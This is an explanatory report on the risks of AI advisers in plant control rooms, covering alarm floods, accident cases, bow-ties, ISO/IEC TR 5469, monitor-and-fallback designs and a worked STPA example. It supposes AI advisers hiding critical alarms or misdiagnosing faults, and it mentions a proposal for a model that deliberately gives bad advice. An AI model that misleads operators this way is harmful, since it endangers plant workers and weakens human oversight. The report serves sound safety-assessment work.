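# Assessing the risks of AI decision support in safety-critical control rooms: people, technology and organisation

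## Control rooms, AI advice and the idea of a socio-technical system

AI decision support in a control room is software that gives operators predictions, diagnoses or recommended actions, while a person decides what to do. Refineries, chemical plants, offshore operators and nuclear companies have begun to try it. Whether it makes a plant safer depends partly on how good the software is, but also on whether the operator has time to act on a warning, what training the crew has had, what automatic protection is in place, and how the company treats someone who stops production over a false alarm. A growing number of safety researchers therefore want the assessment to cover people, equipment and organisation together, with the AI as one part of the whole.

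### The operator's job

A control room operator runs a plant mostly through screens. In highly automated plants, one or two people often manage the entire process from a central room, according to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an introduction by the consultancy Human Reliability. Automatic controllers hold each temperature, pressure and tank level near its target. The operator watches how the readings change, adjusts targets, starts and stops equipment, and works out what has gone wrong when the readings stop making sense.

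Control room work involves a lot of talking. Field staff have to go out to inspect a pump or turn a valve by hand, and they and the operator must be talking about the same pump or valve. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), mentions poorer communication as one of the often overlooked risks of moving control into a central room.

Nobody can watch every reading at once, so plants have alarms. An alarm is a sound and a flashing message that alert the operator when a measurement has passed a set limit and somebody needs to act. When alarms come faster than the operator can deal with them, engineers call this an alarm flood. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, takes its definition from an American standard and a British industry guide, and gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the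 rate drops below five in ten minutes. Each alarm needs thought and usually an action. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering puts ten in ten minutes at the edge of what a person can manage, and only for short periods and if the alarms are simple. It adds that rates in the hundreds, lasting for hours, are common.

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had such an alarm flood on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm upset the plant in the morning, and the crew spent about five hours trying to steady it before a pipe failed in the flare system, which burns off surplus gas. Some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. HSE's investigators found that two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion. That is about one alarm every two and a half seconds, or about 25 times the rate at which a flood begins.

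The 275 alarms only partly explain the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the case, also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, screens that gave no overview of the process, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and efforts to keep the unit running when the crew should have shut it down. Even an operator who managed to answer every alarm would have been working from a false valve reading.

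Plants rely on both equipment and operators for safety. A safety barrier is equipment or a human task meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as a relief valve or an operator's task of closing a line when a gas detector sounds. Emergency shutdown is an automatic function, separate from normal control, that brings the plant to a safe state. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a conference paper from the Halden nuclear safety project in Norway, draws the arrangement as a set of loops. The automatic controllers are innermost, the safety loop with its emergency shutdown surrounds them, and a wider loop includes the control room and its crew. Bye counts everything that directly influences the state of the plant in real time, including operators, as part of the control loop. An AI system whose output goes to an operator during a disturbance is therefore inside the loop,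 even if it is not connected to any valve.

### What AI adds

One of the better documented trials is at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that cracks heavy residual oil with heat. Power fluctuations repeatedly disturbed the unit's steam supply. The steam pressure dipped and a compressor tripped, so the unit shut down and flared gas. Operators could sometimes have prevented this by cutting off less important users of steam, but they learned of the dip too late. TotalEnergies and the automation company Honeywell trained a model on plant data to predict the dips. By late 2025 it had predicted five, on average 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). A follow-up, Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), gives the warning time as 10 to 18 minutes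 and reports that operators had acted on at least two of the alerts.

Twelve minutes is a long time in a control room, but the evidence covers only five events. Both accounts come from TotalEnergies engineers speaking at Honeywell's user conferences, and neither includes the number of false warnings, which an operator would need to judge how seriously to take the next warning.

In the same pilot, a second model predicted when the unit's coke drums would fill, with 75% accuracy. TotalEnergies did not keep it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions that the model did not cover. A third tool, now in extended evaluation, advises on alarms. For more than 300 measuring points, it shows an operator what happened when the alarm sounded before and which response worked best. TotalEnergies' experts approved the guidance beforehand.

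*On human terms*, an article from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, reports that the Norwegian energy company Equinor tested an AI assistant for the control room with operators in a simulator. Equinor ended the project after the assistant's decisions proved not reliable enough.

In August 2026, the start-up Atomic Canyon and three industry bodies released an AI assistant for the American nuclear industry, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). It searches operating records, repair procedures and public regulatory papers to answer plant workers' questions. It serves the whole plant rather than the control room in particular, and an engineer who uses it at a desk has time to check the answer. Bye sees no regulatory concern in that kind of use, but argues that such a system becomes part of the control loop once it feeds into live advice for operators,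 and that a company should then treat it like any other advisory system there.

An assessor has to distinguish between two technologies in these examples. A predictive model, like the one for steam pressure, takes a fixed set of sensor readings and returns a number or a warning. A language model takes text and returns text, such as an explanation of an alarm, a likely cause or a suggested next step. Because the predictive model's inputs and outputs are narrow, engineers can run it on thousands of past disturbances and count its misses. Bye notes that such models can, to a certain extent, be shown to give the same output for the same input, much like ordinary software. That output may still be the same mistake each time, particularly in a disturbance unlike any in the training data. A language model can be asked anything, and it can produce a fluent answer that is false. Bye contrasts the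 94% of correct answers that might please an AI engineer with the failure rates of around one in a million required in nuclear process control. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an operator can reject a wrong answer, but the gap between them shows how much of the safety case would depend on the operator.

Some products combine the two. Honeywell's assistant, on trial at Port Arthur, also uses language models to advise control room staff, according to IoT M2M Council's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant*. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States divided the work more strictly. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes their tool for nuclear plants, in which physics-based models find the fault from plant data, a layer of explicit logic limits what the language model may say about it, and the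 language model only puts the diagnosis into words. This removes one source of invented faults, but the tool would still phrase a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one.

Honeywell and the petrochemical company Borouge are going further, with agents that act on the operator's behalf to resolve disturbances, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. An agent that acts before anyone has decided is no longer decision support and needs a different assessment.

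### Risk as a set of scenarios

To say that a warning system lowers the risk, one needs an expression for risk. The usual one in process and nuclear safety goes back to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who proposed in 1981 that risk is the answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? Each answer makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, write it as

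R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, i = 1 … n

where sᵢ is an accident scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its consequences, which may be of several kinds at once (deaths, damage, pollution).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fuel terminal has a leak during transfer once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. In nine cases out of ten the operator notices and stops the transfer in time. In the tenth the emergency shutdown has to do it, and it works 99 times in 100. The risk is then three triplets:

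| Scenario | Times per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, operator stops the transfer | 0.09 | An hour's delay |
| Leak, operator misses it, emergency shutdown works | 0.0099 | A day's lost operation |
| Leak, operator misses it, emergency shutdown fails | 0.0001 | Fire, three deaths |

Multiplying the yearly frequency of each outcome by its number of deaths and adding the results gives 0.0003 expected deaths a year. Kaplan and Garrick advised against relying on that figure alone. An accident that kills 300 people once in a million years gives the same figure as this fire, but few people would call the two risks the same.

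If an added AI warning raises the operator's success from 90% to 95%, the fire becomes half as frequent. If operators come to wait for the warning and stop looking for leaks themselves, and their success drops to 80%, the fire becomes twice as frequent as it was without AI. The software and the shutdown valve are identical in both cases, but people work with the software differently. The triplet has no separate place for this difference, so the analysis reflects it only if the analyst includes it in the likelihoods.

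### From coal faces to control rooms

The idea that machines must be studied together with the people around them is older than the use of computers in industry. In 1951 Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study of British coal mines that had switched to mechanised "longwall" working. Before the change, small groups of miners who had chosen one another did the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the seam. The new method divided the job among about forty men over three shifts, with one task each. The machinery was better, but output was disappointing, and absence and ill feeling rose. Poor work on one shift caused problems for the next, and no group was responsible for the whole job. Trist and Bamforth concluded that the redesign of the technical system had inadvertently broken the social one. The term socio-technical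 system came from this study and later Tavistock work. It refers to people, technology and organisation that together produce an outcome none of them produces alone.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had worked on control rooms for decades, applied the idea to accident research. In a 1997 article he described safety as the shared responsibility of several levels, from government and regulators through company management to the people at the controls. People at each level are under pressure to save money and effort. They adapt in steps that seem sensible from their own position, but together these steps can move the plant towards an accident that nobody intended. The crew at Milford Haven who kept a malfunctioning unit running fit this picture fairly well.

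Flehmig and colleagues build on Rasmussen's work and take five attributes of socio-technical systems from a 2024 textbook by Zarei. They argue that a plant where AI advises operators has all five.

The first is interdependence, meaning that the behaviour of the whole system comes from the interaction of its parts. An AI alert affects the plant only through an operator's action. A 12-minute warning at Port Arthur is useful because a person there can cut the steam load within that time.

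Complexity here means many connected parts with feedback between them. The AI, the operator's thinking, the team's routines and the regulations all affect one another. This feedback can make the evidence misleading. If an operator heeds a warning and sheds load, the pressure dip may never happen, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the log.

They use "emergence" to mean behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the individual parts. Their example is complacency, which can develop when an undertrained crew uses a very reliable AI system. Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem, because the software works very well.

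Non-linearity means that effects are not proportional to their causes. For example, if a small sensor fault makes the AI's output look slightly odd and the operator is already a little doubtful, the combination can be enough for someone to ignore a critical warning. At Milford Haven, a valve that showed open when it was shut was a small fault of this sort that played a large part in the accident.

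The last, adaptability, is the capacity to adjust to changes in rules, technology or surroundings, as when a company retrains its operators and resets the AI after a new regulation. Flehmig and colleagues present it as a strength, but Rasmussen's drift is also adaptation, so it would be safer to describe adaptability as a capacity that can be a strength or a weakness.

The five attributes are terms for describing a system and do not measure it. Flehmig and colleagues support them with short imagined examples, and most plants with an experienced crew and an old-fashioned alarm panel would also fit them. An assessor can use the attributes to decide where to look for problems that a test of the AI alone would miss, including ways that operators and AI fail together.

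### What automation leaves to people

The best known account of such trouble, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), appeared long before the present systems. It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

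Taking over is hard for several reasons. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has only watched screens for years may control the process no better than a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people acquire it by using it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge observes that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. They also have to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

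Watching is no easier, as experiments on vigilance had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule it.

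Most of this concerns automatic control, where the machine acts, but Bainbridge also considered computers that advise and was not much more hopeful about them. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly and less smoothly than one who has worked out the sequence of actions, and gets no practice in working it out. She cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

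It is unclear how far this applies to a modern assistant. Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments with the displays and computers of around 1980, and she gives no figure for how quickly skill fades in a control room. She also makes an exception for control rooms where alarms come often through the day, because operators there get plenty of practice on the job. TotalEnergies found the alarm guidance at Port Arthur most valuable for new operators, who would otherwise have learned the plant by puzzling over its alarms. Neither account of the pilot describes how these operators manage when the guidance is switched off.

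Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She also recommended training in general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. The plants that run best, with the fewest interventions, may need to spend the most on training. Bye, asking the same questions about AI forty-three years later, suggests what he calls a wild idea, letting a language model randomly mix bad advice with good so that operators stay alert. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea, deliberately raising the computer's failure rate, and thought it a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

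## Describing the system: what the AI does and what else protects the plant

How much harm bad advice can do depends on what else protects the plant. If an operator follows a wrong diagnosis, the usual result is lost production at a plant with a good automatic shutdown, but people can die if the operator's response is the only protection. An assessment therefore starts by describing the AI's role and the protection around it. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British safety consultancy Adelard for the UK's nuclear regulator, recommends this order, with the analyst considering the whole system that the AI influences before looking for hazards in the AI component.

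Many assessments skip describing the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), a conference paper by three safety specialists at Equinor, identifies two common approaches that leave this step out. Some assessors only test how well the model predicts under laboratory-like conditions. Others use very broad frameworks, such as one from the American standards institute NIST with hundreds of entries, which are hard to comply with in practice. Neither approach covers the particular plant. A model that misses one gas leak in fifty may work well alongside gas detectors at every pump but be a poor replacement for them.

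### Layers of control

The loops that Bye draws around a process give the first thing to write down, which is the layer that the AI's output reaches.

Bye mentions a case from the chemical industry that concerns the innermost layer, the automatic controllers. A classic controller would not work for the level in a tank, so engineers trained a machine-learning agent to control it, and the agent worked perfectly. Before allowing such an agent in a nuclear plant, Bye would first ask whether it is confined, meaning it has a limited set of inputs and outputs. Engineers can test a confined controller for its intended use. In terms of the risk triplet, confinement and testing deal with what can go wrong and how likely it is, while back-up safety systems deal with the consequences.

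Those back-ups form the safety loop. Designers of emergency shutdowns have traditionally relied on analogue back-ups, on mathematical proofs that the logic is correct, and on diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment for the same job so that one flaw cannot disable all of it. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital electronics in the safety loop, and Bye does not think the loop is ready for AI.

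Most decision support belongs to the next layer, the loop that includes the operator. There, AI can help detect a problem, diagnose it, plan a response or carry out the response, and the description should state which of these it does. An operator can compare a suggested diagnosis with the readings on the screens, but may have nothing to compare if an AI filter has hidden the relevant alarm. Bye asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" For an alarm filter, that depends largely on whether the operator can still see the unfiltered list.

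Offline work, such as planning maintenance, designing equipment and reviewing past incidents, is outside the loops. People have time to check an answer before acting on it, but the work can still affect the live plant in two ways.

The direct way is to connect the software to the control room, as could happen with the nuclear industry's new assistant. For example, engineers might use a language model to sort thousands of old incident reports. If the company then links it to the live alarm list, the model can show an operator what worked last time. Bye also mentions expert centres, where specialists use such a system and change the process themselves.

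AI can also affect safety more slowly, through latent failures, which are faults that maintenance or design work leaves in the plant and that nobody notices until the equipment has to work. Even an offline AI planning tool weakens the safety loop if it wrongly postpones a shutdown valve test. Bye thinks there is probably no fixed rule for when a system is in the control loop. An assessor has to trace who receives the output, what they do with it and how soon, and repeat this whenever the company connects the software to something new.

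### The bow-tie and three roles for AI

An assessor who knows the layer still needs to find out which accidents the AI could affect. Equinor does this with a bow-tie diagram, a common tool in the oil and gas industry. The knot in the middle represents one unwanted event, such as an escape of flammable liquid. Its possible causes are on the left and its possible consequences are on the right. The analyst draws barriers on each line from a cause to the knot to show what should prevent the event, and barriers on the right to show what should limit the harm once it has happened.

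Ringstad and colleagues call the equipment in a barrier its technical elements and the operators' safety-critical tasks its operational elements. Many barriers need both. AI can then have three roles:

- It can be a technical barrier itself, for example by shutting down equipment as an accident develops.
- It can influence technical barriers, for example by monitoring their condition and picking out unusual patterns in data from around the plant.
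- It can influence operators' safety-critical tasks, for example by diagnosing the state of the plant during an alarm flood.

The Equinor paper uses the term "performance shaping factor" for the second and third roles. Analysts of human error use this term for a condition, such as time pressure or training, that raises or lowers the chance of a mistake. The paper extends it to equipment.

To see where an alarm adviser belongs, take an imaginary plant with a vessel that separates gas from liquid. The event at the knot is that the vessel overfills and liquid escapes. One possible cause is a blocked outlet. During an alarm flood, the adviser groups the alarms and names a likely cause. The line through the bow-tie might have four barriers:

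| Side | Barrier | Kind | What the adviser can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Operator sees the level rising and cuts the feed | Operational | How soon the operator finds the cause |
| Left | Automatic trip closes the inlet | Technical | Nothing directly |
| Right | Gas detectors switch off sources of ignition | Technical | Nothing directly |
| Right | Operator isolates the section and sends field staff away | Operational | How soon the operator accepts that the escape is real |

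In the bow-tie diagram, the adviser influences two of the operator's tasks, one on each side of the knot, but is not itself a barrier. If it correctly identifies the blocked outlet, the operator has more time for both tasks. If it wrongly diagnoses a faulty level sensor, the operator may leave the feed running and later be slow to believe the gas alarms. One wrong diagnosis therefore weakens two barriers that people tend to read as separate chances to stop the accident.

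If the adviser and the automatic trip take their level reading from the same instrument, a fault in it could both mislead the operator and disable the trip. Ringstad and colleagues write that technical barriers should be independent of one another as far as practicable. An assessor should therefore list the adviser's data sources next to those of the trip.

Ringstad and colleagues also point out that plants have plenty of training data from normal operation but little from incidents. A model that predicts well on an ordinary day may therefore do badly in the disturbance the barrier is meant to handle. The bow-tie can show which barriers such a failure would affect, but not by how much. They accept that their approach still lacks practical tools.

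### Usage levels and technology classes

Engineers who design electronic safety systems have another classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in January 2024. It classifies an AI system by its usage level, meaning how far the system takes part in a safety function, and by its technology class, meaning how far engineers can show that the system is sound. The report offers guidance and is not binding. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.

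There are six usage levels. The examples for A1, B1 and B2 in this table are invented, and the others follow the report.

| Level | Use of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A neural network that trips the plant |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnosis of faults within the safety system |
| B1 | Only in developing the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip logic |
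| B2 | Only in developing the safety system, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design a status display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | AI that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | Software in a "sandbox" that cannot reach the safety system |

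Class I is for AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. An example is a simple formula whose parameters they set by hand. In class II the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that cover what is missing. For class III, nobody knew of suitable methods when the report came out. One product can contain components from several classes. The program libraries under a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

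The level and class together determine what the designers have to do. From A1 to C, a class II system needs its own set of extra requirements, and for a class III system, according to the report, no known set would reduce the risk enough. At these levels, the model also may not keep learning while in use. At level D, existing methods are sufficient for all three classes, and the model may keep learning. A designer with a complicated neural network therefore has good reason to prefer D to C.

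Decision support alongside an independent shutdown is close to this line. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) puts its warning system for operators who refuel ships with hydrogen at level D, on the grounds that a conventional shutdown works independently of the AI, so a fault in the AI cannot stop it from working. Level C seems the better reading, because the warning is meant to let operators act before a shutdown becomes necessary. If it succeeds, the operators' actions mean the shutdown has to act less often, even if the two systems' wiring is completely separate. TR 5469 gives exactly this kind of effect as its example of level C.

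The usage level also doesn't measure how much a plant depends on an adviser. It describes how the AI relates to safety functions in electronic equipment, which don't include operators' tasks. An adviser could be at level C whether operators rely on it for several tasks in the bow-tie or seldom look at it.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, its first part will contain requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which is to contain examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues also describe TS 22440 as still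 under development. For now, a company can follow the guidance in TR 5469 but has no finished specification to comply with.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers put too much effort into making AI itself safe, when they could often arrange the plant so that the plant's safety does not depend on the AI. An independent shutdown is central to their argument.

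They reason that AI is software, so if safety depends on it, it needs the same level of assurance as any other safety-critical software. Testing alone cannot provide this. To be 95% confident that a system fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 340 years. They could run many copies at once, but the tests would still have to resemble the real disturbances. Engineers therefore need to understand or restrict the AI's inner workings, which excludes or limits the most capable models. They could instead have a monitor reject every output that breaks a set of rules, but it would also reject outputs that were better than those the rules allow.

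Winther and Fredriksen point out that companies usually want AI for some reason other than safety. A car maker, for example, may want AI for smoother cruise control. That AI is not critical to safety if a separate system with radar and simple rules prevents collisions.

One proposed design adds an AI controller and a monitor to a plant that already has a control system and an independent safety function. In every control cycle, the monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the existing controller for the next cycle. If the AI performs badly, the existing controller takes over. If this does not help, the safety function shuts the plant down as before. The engineers have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function, but they do not have to show that the AI is always right, because its errors reduce production and are now a problem of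 reliability rather than safety.

Winther and Fredriksen also consider plants with no independent safety function. In these plants, the monitor has to detect trouble early enough for the old controller to prevent an unsafe state. Whether this is possible depends on how fast the process can change. The engineers must show that the arrangement works and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen think this arrangement is often workable, but prefer the one with a separate safety function.

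In a two-page position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) cite this argument and extend it to more kinds of AI. They would treat the AI as an untrusted black box, check it from outside and build several layers of defence, so that no single failure can cause an accident. They note that checking becomes harder as the AI does more of the work. Ordinary software can compare a proposed valve position with a fixed limit, but no such limit exists for a paragraph of advice from a language model. They expect that the checker for such a system will often need AI too, and want it to be different from the system it checks and demonstrably more reliable. The paper reports no trial of such a checker.

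The case for safe use is convincing for an AI that controls valves, because it relies on simple equipment whose behaviour engineers know how to demonstrate. Decision support is different because its output goes to a person, and Winther and Fredriksen expressly leave human-AI interaction out of their paper. In their design, an electronic monitor applies the same rule in every cycle. When the AI gives advice instead, the operator has to do much of the monitor's work, and an operator who was right to follow the advice forty times will probably check it less carefully the next time.

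Ringstad and colleagues criticise the widespread assumption that a human can always act as the last barrier against AI errors. TR 5469 similarly warns that human supervisors sometimes do not reduce the risk enough and can add to it. Its example is a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going unusually slowly, not knowing that the road is icy. In a control room, operators may also have to work out whether the plant or the AI has gone wrong, and Adelard expects this task to fall to them.

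### When the shutdown has to act more often

Even a perfectly independent shutdown sometimes fails. Engineers call each occasion on which it has to act a demand. If demands are rare and every failure of the shutdown leads to an accident, then

F = D × P

where F is the number of accidents per year, D the number of demands per year, and P the probability that the shutdown fails on demand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has one demand every five years (D = 0.2) and that its shutdown fails once in a hundred demands (P = 0.01). F is then 0.002, or one accident in 500 years. An adviser that helps operators avoid half of the demands reduces this to one in 1,000 years. But if the same adviser also causes four new demands every ten years, D becomes 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and the plant can expect an accident every 200 years. To get back to one in 500 years, the company would have to improve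 the shutdown until it failed only four times in a thousand demands.

An adviser could cause demands on the safety function in several ways. An operator may take the wrong action after a wrong diagnosis, or lose time waiting for advice. A crew with a good warning system may also start to run the plant closer to its limits because they expect to hear of trouble early. Winther and Fredriksen recognise that an AI's unexpected behaviour is likely to trigger the safety function, and they keep the old controller in their design to limit how often this happens. In a control room with an AI adviser, the closest equivalent to the old controller is the operator's own skill, which Bainbridge expected to fade.

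P can change as well. Many plants let staff bypass an automatic trip, for instance while they repair a sensor. If an AI adviser wrongly attributes a high reading to a broken sensor, someone may bypass the trip when the plant needs it. If this happens in one demand in fifty, P rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, and accidents become about three times as frequent. Separate wiring would not prevent such a bypass. The description of the system should therefore include who may bypass the shutdown and what information they use to decide.

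Some accidents have no automatic protection. A leak may be too small or too far from a detector to trigger a shutdown, so protection depends on an operator noticing a slow change in pressure. If the AI adviser wrongly attributes that change to a harmless cause, the error is a safety problem from the start and can't be treated as only a reliability problem.

This doesn't mean that advisers generally make shutdowns more frequent. Their designers intend them to make shutdowns less frequent, and a warning like the one at Port Arthur could well do that. A company can count its shutdowns before and after it installs an adviser, but at one demand every five years it would need decades of records to notice that the rate had doubled. An assessor has to estimate beforehand how operators will respond, and Bye thinks most modern methods of human reliability analysis can still do this, because they start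 from the person's task rather than the technology.

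## Finding hazards in the interaction of operator, AI and organisation

Analysts have to identify the wrong ways operators could respond to an AI adviser, and the causes, before they can estimate how often those responses will occur. Most process plants identify hazards by looking for parts that fail or readings that stray from their design values. That is not enough here, because the equipment, the AI and the operator can each behave as the designers expected and still cause an accident together.

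### Accidents without a broken part

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Leveson (2026) describes the case in detail in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace the reactor's catalyst. Operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone at the plant believed could not react with the catalyst. It did react, and gas formed. Liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its limit, and an automatic device shut the line to the flare to keep the liquid out. The device worked as its designers had intended, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst.

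None of the protective equipment had failed. The operators ignored alarms and added heat when the reactor was already too hot, but nobody had trained them to start up this unit, and they expected alarms and pressure swings during a start. They also thought the reactor was warming too slowly, because their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The belief that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst had been correct for the original catalyst, as tests had shown, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. An AI adviser trained on the plant's older records would probably have made the same mistake.

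Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain why engineers miss accidents caused by interactions between parts when they check each part separately and then combine the results. That method works if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, if there is no feedback between the parts, and if the analyst can examine the interactions between two parts at a time. An AI adviser breaks at least the first two conditions. Operators behave differently when they have one, and the supplier may train the next version on their responses to it.

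The handbook gives an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals kept breaking even though they were the same as those in the real aircraft. The software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to give the pilots the missing feedback, although stronger pedals or more training might also have reduced the damage.

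### The four steps of STPA, applied to an alarm adviser

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. An analyst lists everyone and everything that can act on the plant, asks which of their actions could be dangerous and when, and then looks for what might cause those actions. Analysts can start from a rough sketch, while the design is still easy to change.

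The following example uses a reactor from a classroom exercise in Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*. A toxic catalyst flows into the reactor, and the reaction gives off heat, which water and a condenser remove. The rest of the example is imaginary. The company has added an AI adviser that ranks the alarms during an alarm flood, shows the top eight on the main screen and names one likely cause. The operator decides what to do. An independent emergency shutdown closes the catalyst feed if the temperature gets too high.

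The first step is to list the losses that the people with a stake in the plant want to prevent. Thomas's exercise has two, deaths from exposure to the toxic chemical (L1) and economic loss (L2). The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

- H1: The reactor exceeds its safe temperature or pressure (L1, L2).
- H2: Toxic material escapes (L1, L2).
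- H3: The plant cannot produce (L2).

"The adviser names the wrong cause" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. An analyst who started from it would look only for accidents in which the AI is wrong. The analyst can also reverse the hazards to get the first safety requirements, for example that the reactor must stay below its safe temperature.

The second step is the control structure, normally a diagram of who can direct what and what information comes back. For this plant it might contain the following:

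| Controller | Can do | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plant management | Set staffing, procedures and training; approve updates of the adviser | Incident reports, production figures |
| AI supplier | Change the adviser's model and settings | Alarm records from the plant, twice a year |
| Maintenance | Repair, calibrate or bypass sensors and trips | Fault reports |
| Operator | Cut the catalyst feed, add cooling, trip the reactor | Readings, alarms, the adviser's suggestions, calls from field staff |
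| AI adviser | Select the alarms for the main screen | Sensor readings and alarm signals |
| Emergency shutdown | Close the catalyst feed | Readings from its own temperature sensors |

Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by asking who has authority. The adviser has no authority over the operator, so the cause it suggests counts as information, not control. It does control the alarm display. Confusing the two does little harm to the analysis, because the analyst considers missing or wrong information again in the fourth step.

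The table already shows two gaps. Maintenance sends nothing to the supplier, so the supplier will not know that a sensor is new. The operator also gets no notice when the supplier changes the model.

In the third step, the analyst goes through each action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities. The action may be missing when the plant needs it, or someone may take it when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. An action that continues for some time may also stop too soon or go on too long. The handbook calls these four categories provably complete, but that does not guarantee that an analyst will think of every case within them. Some unsafe control actions for the example are:

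| Controller | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Missing | Does not cut the catalyst feed when the reactor has lost its cooling water | H1, H2 |
| AI adviser | Harmful | Leaves the low-flow alarm for cooling water off the main screen while the flow is failing | H1, H2 |
| Maintenance | Harmful | Bypasses the high-temperature trip while the reactor is overheating | H1, H2 |
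| Operator | Harmful | Trips the reactor when only a sensor has failed | H3 |
| Operator | Too late | Cuts the feed after the reaction has begun to run away | H1, H2 |
| Operator | Stops too soon | Ends the extra cooling while the reaction is still giving off too much heat | H1, H2 |
| AI supplier | Too early | Installs an update before anyone has tested it on rare, dangerous alarm floods | H1, H2, H3 |
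| Management | Missing | Does not retrain operators when an update changes how the adviser ranks alarms | H1, H2, H3 |

Each entry gives the real state of the plant. A belief, such as "when the operator thinks the sensor is faulty", belongs in the fourth step. The emergency shutdown is not a reason to remove any entries, because STPA is a worst-case method and the shutdown might be out of service or too slow.

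The same scheme also covers over-reliance on the AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which applies STPA to algorithms in public administration, treats a person's failure to overturn a tool's wrong recommendation as a missing control action.

In the fourth step, the analyst asks why an unsafe control action would occur, and then why each cause arose. In the first row, the reactor has lost its cooling water and the operator leaves the feed open. An operator who knew that the water had gone would probably cut the feed, so the analyst looks for a false belief about the plant, which STPA calls a flawed process model. Here the operator believes that the reactor is at its normal temperature and that a sensor is wrong, because the adviser has named "faulty temperature sensor" as the likely cause.

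The interface is part of the answer. The low-flow alarm is ranked ninth, and the main screen has room for only eight. The adviser names a single cause without showing which readings support or contradict it. To check the cooling-water flow, the operator would have to open another page while new alarms arrive every few seconds.

Training also contributed. The operators had practised with the adviser on twelve past floods. It diagnosed all twelve correctly, so they never had to reject its diagnosis. The written procedure includes an instruction to "consider" the suggested cause but does not list what to check before leaving the feed open.

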